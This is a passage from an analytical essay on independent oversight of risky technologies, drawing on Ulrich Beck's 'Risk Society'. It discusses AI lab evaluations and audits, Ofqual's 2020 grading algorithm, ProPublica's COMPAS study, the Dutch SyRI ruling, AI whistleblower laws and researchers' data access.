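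Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Embedded evaluation fits his account to some extent, since OpenAI promised it after Anthropic did, though OpenAI's version was weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's idea of the top is inadequate and that the strategy also speeds up the race to build more powerful models.

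The history of boilers partly supports both sides. Hartford's inspectors had been working for four decades when Massachusetts adopted a detailed boiler code in 1907, so legislators had expertise to draw on. But they wanted it only after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905.

Evaluators are probably learning things from the voluntary schemes that a regulator will need to know, such as which documents to ask for and how long a serious review takes. METR could hardly have learned from outside that OpenAI's training runs were unmonitored. This supports the second reading about knowledge, but the sceptics' objection about power remains unanswered, because a developer may narrow its next agreement with an evaluator who becomes too troublesome.

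### Proposals for independent audits

Several people have proposed ways to strengthen auditors' position. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed independent audits of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to private information. They described four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers distinguish a brief visit from a thorough investigation, which they cannot do if told only that a company was "audited".

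In 2025 California considered a bill, SB 813, that would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The original version would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to submit to stricter checks than the state could devise, but the bill did not pass. The danger of such a scheme is that a weak certificate would leave an injured person worse off than no certificate. Similarly, in Beck's examples, compliance with a pollution limit counted against people who were sick.

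Amodei rejects that kind of exchange, arguing in his November essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license, and a law requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a narrower proposal, that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but does not settle who would judge that documentation.

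The most important part of Amodei's proposal would let the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. He wants a well-defined procedure so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments, given the present state of risk assessment. He would still rather have officials make those judgments than trust companies to assess their own products.

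## How courts, outside experts and insiders make monitoring answerable

Giving officials the power to block a dangerous model would place one strong authority above the companies, but Beck did not think one authority could do the whole job. In the last chapter of *Risk Society*, he argued that modern society has no control centre. He wanted courts, newspapers, citizens' groups and the experts' own colleagues to share the work of checking.

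### Politics outside parliament

Beck used the term "sub-politics" for decisions made outside parliament and government that shape society. A parliament may debate a small tax for months while companies automate their offices and laboratories learn to alter genes. These changes may affect people's lives far more than the tax, but nobody votes on them because they count as business or science. Ministers who had no part in planning them then have to present them to voters as their own idea.

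Beck expected that requiring companies to get parliament's approval first would mainly create bureaucratic obstacles to research and automation. He put more hope in other people who influence society from outside parliament. He noticed that officials often ignored expensive studies they had ordered until television or a mass-circulation newspaper reported them. Judges had also gained influence, because experts contradicted one another in disputes over nuclear power and somebody had to choose between them.

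Beck called strong, independent courts and media two of the main pillars of his remedy, but he thought they needed help, because a judge or a reporter may not recognize a technical danger or know that a safer method exists. The people who could tell them mostly work for the organizations concerned. These organizations check whether staff follow the rules, but they seldom ask whether the rules or the product are wrong. Beck wanted the law to make room for self-criticism through alternative evaluations, alternative ways of practising a profession, and open argument about consequences. "Only when medicine opposes medicine, nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics", he wrote, can outsiders judge what experts are preparing for them. He compared the right to criticize one's own profession or employer to the right to strike, which workers also had to fight for.

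Beck did not say what laws or bodies this would require, and called the matter "a completely unwritten page". Others have since worked out parts of the answer, mostly without Beck in mind.

### The exam grades of August 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. The education secretary still wanted students to receive grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual, the exam regulator, developed a statistical model with the exam boards to produce the grades.

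For A levels, the exams on which universities base most of their offers, teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers were optimistic. Ofqual calculated in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, that their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year.

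In larger classes, the model therefore used the teachers' ranking of students but not the grades they had proposed. It predicted what share of a school's students would get each grade in a subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Suppose the prediction for a history class of 20 was 10% A, 30% B, 40% C, 15% D and 5% U (a fail). The top two students got an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the next three a D. The last student failed, even if his teacher had expected a D. No student could get an A*, because the prediction included none.

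Statistical predictions are unreliable for very small groups, so where fewer than five students took a subject, the teachers' grades stood. For groups of five to 15, the exam boards combined the teachers' grades with the statistical ones. This was statistically sound, but it meant that private school students more often kept their teachers' grades, because small classes are more common in private schools. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), a statement from the barristers' chambers of one claimant's counsel, argues that the algorithm disproportionately affected state school students in large classes.

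Students received their results on Thursday 13 August 2020. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues report in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that the model lowered 39% of A-level entries below the teachers' grades and raised just over 2%. One candidate in ten lost three grades or more in total. Students marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education. On Friday, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a west London comprehensive, sent the first formal letter of a legal challenge (Leigh Day, *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading*, 2020). On Monday, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chairman, Roger Taylor, told reporters that Ofqual had taken "the wrong road" (Euronews, 2020).

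Robodebt took almost five years to reach the same point. It helped the students that a quarter of a million of them got their results on the same morning, when universities were about to fill their places. Many also knew roughly what their teachers had expected. People received Robodebt notices separately, over several years, and each could think the mistake was their own.

It is less clear than the protesters believed that poorer students did worse. After allowing for school and choice of subjects, Noden and colleagues found no evidence that a candidate's social background affected the chance of losing three grades. But the complaint was largely about schools, and an analysis that allows for school is a poor way to find out whether some kinds of school lost more than others. Noden and colleagues did not set out to explain those differences, and they lacked background information for more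 than 40% of candidates at private schools.

Outside experts had tried to get involved much earlier. According to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*, the Royal Statistical Society wrote to Ofqual in April to warn of some of the challenges and suggest two of its fellows as advisers. The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, later complained that Ofqual would consider the two only with a non-disclosure agreement that gave them "real concern". Ofqual (2020) replied that it had sent the society assurances about the agreement on 3 July and that the complaint had spread misunderstanding. Two more statisticians might not have changed the model, but *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models in all four parts of the United Kingdom, concluded that more outside technical challenge might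 have helped. It also found that few people had looked at individual students' results before the exam boards released them.

The reversal had drawbacks that drew no protests. Students whose teachers had graded strictly now competed for university places with students whose teachers had been generous, and they could not tell this from their results. No one can say whether the teachers' grades or the model's were more accurate, because nobody sat the exams.

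The consequences also fell unevenly on those in charge. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the most senior official at the Department for Education lost his job, while the education secretary kept his for another year. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had more or less followed the education secretary's request for the usual pattern of grades.

### What a county's records revealed

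Protest works best when people know that something has happened to them. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail before trial may know that a program rated him dangerous, but he cannot tell from his own case whether the program treats people like him unfairly. To find out, someone has to collect thousands of cases. People independent of the organization whose risks are in dispute can provide this kind of technical evidence, called counter-expertise, if they can get the data.

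In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions and kept the calculations secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters studied the scores without seeing the calculations. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial and the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in two years. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county's website, matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested again within two years.

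The errors in COMPAS's risk ratings worked against black defendants in two ways. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of the black ones.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was similar for black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants with such scores.

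### Why both sides could be right

Later in 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this conflict is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Amsterdam later ran into the same conflict with Smart Check.

Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders that the program flags, and v the share of its flags that are right. In a group of one, it rightly flags p × c people. If a share v of all flags is right, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − p people who do not reoffend gives the rate of false alarms:

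false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If a program flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups and its flags are right equally often in both, but the groups reoffend at different rates, its false alarm rates must differ. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. A program that flags 60% of reoffenders and is right in 60% of its flags would wrongly flag 40% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group and about 27% in the second.

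| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 27% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but a person who will never reoffend is 50% more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so ProPublica and Northpointe were bound to disagree as long as each used its own measure.

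The proof does not make the measures equally good for every purpose. False alarms deserve a great deal of weight if a flag may keep someone in jail. The proof also takes p as given, although ProPublica could count only arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

The argument got this far because ProPublica published its data, which Northpointe and several academics reanalysed. Counter-experts also make mistakes, and publishing their data helps others find them. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two full years, but had kept some of them if they reoffended. This mistake inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but made little difference to the false alarm rates.

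The consequences were modest. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS in sentencing, but required a written warning that studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk. Nobody had to stop selling or using the program. ProPublica also had little earlier research to build on. It cites a review of 19 risk assessment methods, which found that most had been tested in only one or two American studies, often conducted by the people who had developed the method.

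### A court that could not see the model

The Dutch government was less open than the Broward County sheriff. Its welfare-fraud system, SyRI, let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data about the residents of a neighbourhood, including their work, debts, benefits and housing. Software compared the records with a risk model and listed the people who seemed worth investigating. The government did not tell residents that it had processed their data, and it refused to publish the model or its indicators, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour to them.

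Several civil rights groups sued the state, and the FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they objected that neither they nor anyone else could check how the system pursued it. They noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of discrimination, and that the state had given them no way to establish that this risk was under control.

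The ruling put the side that insisted on secrecy at a disadvantage. The judges asked whether the law contained enough safeguards to justify the intrusion, which they could answer by reading the law. If they had asked the claimants to prove that the model discriminated, the claimants would have lost, because they had never seen it. Galina Meister, the software developer who wanted to know who had got the job she applied for, was not helped in this way.

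Both houses of the Dutch parliament had passed the SyRI law without opposition, which supports Beck's view that democracy needs courts as well as parliaments. But independent courts are clearly not enough, because during the same years the Council of State was upholding the all-or-nothing rule against parents in the childcare benefits scandal. It probably mattered that the parents appealed one at a time against decisions about their own paperwork, whereas Dutch law let organizations challenge SyRI as a whole, on behalf of people who did not know the system had processed their data.

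The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the ruling struck down only one law, and the agencies that had wanted it still wanted the data. In 2024, the Dutch Senate approved a law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", that allows public bodies and some private ones to pool data to fight crime and fraud.

### Who may warn, and whom

Developers know their software from the inside, as the judges in The Hague and the reporters in Florida could not, and this is why Beck cared so much about people who criticize their own employers. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been telling departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They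 pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Bill in the US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Whistleblower Directive covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection? | Staff of frontier developers whose job is to deal with critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Employees and contractors |
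| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and substantial dangers to the public |
| To whom? | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The employer or an authority, and in some cases the public | Managers, regulators or Congress |

Each of these measures leaves a different gap. SB 53 covers reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, as the letter's signatories wanted, but only if the danger is catastrophic, and it was not written to protect a salesperson who overhears something alarming. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that salesperson if they report something illegal. EU law covers nearly everyone who works for a company, and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But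 they have to be reporting a breach of the law, and most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. American law also applies when an American company dismisses an engineer in San Francisco. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill in Congress would close several of these gaps, but it had not become law when SB 53 took effect.

Protection against dismissal helps people to raise concerns, but their superiors can still ignore them. Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services and Sandra Palmen at the Dutch tax authority both put their warnings in writing, and their superiors carried on anyway. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and inform directors every quarter. The quarterly updates will make it hard for directors to claim later that they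 did not know, though they may still do nothing.

### Data for researchers

Whistleblowers are rare, so outsiders need a way to study a company without one. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two rights they can use to study the largest platforms and search engines.

The stronger right covers data that the public cannot see. A researcher who suspects that a video app steers teenagers towards extreme diets might want to know what it recommended to a sample of them. She applies to a national regulator, often the Irish one, because many platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to supply the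 data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then rules on the objection.

Researchers could not use this procedure until 29 October 2025, about 20 months after the Act came fully into force, because the Commission first had to write the detailed rules.

The weaker right covers data that are already public, such as posts and the number of people who shared them. Researchers at nonprofits can use it too. Applications go directly to the platform, which has many opportunities to delay them. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, went to court for X's data on the German election of February 2025. A judge ordered X to provide the data, but X contested the order, and the election was over before the group could study it. In October 2025 the Commission took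 the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting data too burdensome. Two months later it fined X, partly for obstructing researchers.

Article 40 is still a considerable advance, because a regulator now backs the researcher's request. But ProPublica could not have used the stronger right by itself, since a newsroom is not normally a research organization. The right also covers only platforms. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the AI Act contains nothing comparable, so a researcher who wants to examine a hiring tool or a welfare model depends on the owner's goodwill. Sometimes the owner shares only documents, as when researchers studied how Austria's employment service sorted jobseekers.

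### Designs for outside audits

Hartmann and colleagues propose extending these rights to civil society groups and investigative journalists, and giving outsiders access to data and models for high-risk systems under the AI Act. They think outsiders cannot learn enough by sending a system questions and recording its answers. They also warn that platforms may use their market power over academics who depend on them for data. They want to include civil society groups and journalists because a company finds it harder to keep all of them friendly.

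In the 2022 paper *Outsider Oversight*, the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors looked at how other industries organize outside audits. They found that any audit design has to settle what the auditors examine, how independent they are, what access they get, what professional standards bind them, and what happens after they report. ProPublica's audit of the COMPAS risk scores was independent, and Florida's public records law gave the reporters access to data, but no professional body had set standards for their work and nobody had to respond to it. To fill such gaps, Raji and her colleagues proposed a national incident reporting system, which would show auditors where to look, and a board to accredit and oversee auditors.

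Accreditation could wrongly exclude some auditors. If a board had existed in 2016 and listened mainly to the industry, it might have refused to accredit ProPublica, which used a method the developer rejected. Accreditation seems justified for auditors who want confidential data, since someone has to make sure they will not leak it, but much less so for those who use public records.

Auditors also need to be able to question what a system is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of black patients among those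 selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who tested only how well the program predicted costs would have found little wrong.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to also ask, in every important audit, who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Ofqual would have had trouble with the questions about who defined the problem and who could contest a decision. Its analysts tested carefully whether the model widened the gaps between groups of students, but students had little chance before results day to discuss how their school's history would affect their grades. Asking these questions does not determine who acts on the answers. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check and then overruled it.

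All of this costs money. ProPublica depends largely on donations, the Cornell study of New York's hiring law relied on 155 students, and a company that objects to a finding can usually afford more statisticians than the people who made it. Legal access makes an investigation cheaper, but someone still has to fund it. It would help if an independent body collected a levy from the companies and distributed it among outside auditors. This would extend the lesson of Gujarat's factories, that auditors should not be paid directly by the companies they audit, to people whom no company would hire.

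### When everyone has an expert

Beck's remedy could also make people trust nobody. If doctors contradict each other in public, some patients will conclude that doctors know nothing, and companies can exploit this. For decades, American tobacco companies funded research to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. An executive at one of them wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

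After the exam protests, the education secretary announced in January 2021 that the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* quotes the office's head, Ed Humpherson, who complained that public debate "veers between blind optimism in their potential and complete rejection". Rejecting algorithms entirely was unreasonable, because teachers' judgements differ between schools, which was why Ofqual had wanted a model.

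But open dispute probably didn't cause the damage in this case. Ofqual published the full details of its method only on results day, so students learned how the model worked at the same time as they learned how it had affected their grades. An argument among statisticians in May might have embarrassed Ofqual, but nobody would have lost a university place because of it. The tobacco case suggests a different safeguard, which is to ask every expert to disclose their data and funding. ProPublica's critics could find its mistake because they had the data, whereas the tobacco companies hid much of what they knew until courts forced them to release their files.

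### Who can organize

Students are well placed to protest because they have phones, are free in August and attract press photographers. Protest is harder for welfare claimants and rejected job applicants, who mostly do not know one another and may not want anyone to know about their troubles.

Football supporters also find it easy to organize, since thousands of them meet every other week. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Towards a Beckian Approach to Social Movements*, applies Beck's idea of sub-politics to their campaigns against surveillance, which began in Britain in the 1980s with opposition to a compulsory identity card for fans. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police facial recognition software reportedly misidentified about 2,000 people. When the police planned to use such software at a match between Cardiff and Swansea in 2020, Football Supporters Europe, a network of fan groups,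 objected that the authorities were treating fans as "test subjects" for unproven technology. Some Cardiff supporters had already worn Halloween masks to a game. In 2022 the network joined 53 civil society groups in asking the European Parliament to protect people from biometric mass surveillance.

Ludvigsen argues that the supporters made a hidden risk visible and learned to frame it as a matter of everyone's rights, but he accepts that they have had limited power to overturn policy. The government dropped the identity card only after a judge's inquiry into the Hillsborough stadium disaster advised against it. Facial recognition had a similar history. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police in South Wales had used it unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, with help from the civil liberties group Liberty. Police forces revised their policies and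 kept using it, including at a match between Arsenal and Tottenham in 2023.

Beck told an interviewer that companies have power because they can say no to a country by investing elsewhere, and that movements have power when they organize people to say no to a company. Supporters can stay away from a match, though few want to, but a claimant who stays away from the welfare office loses her income. Marches and boycotts are therefore a poor remedy for claimants. It matters more that an organization can sue on their behalf without waiting for each of them to discover what a program did to her.
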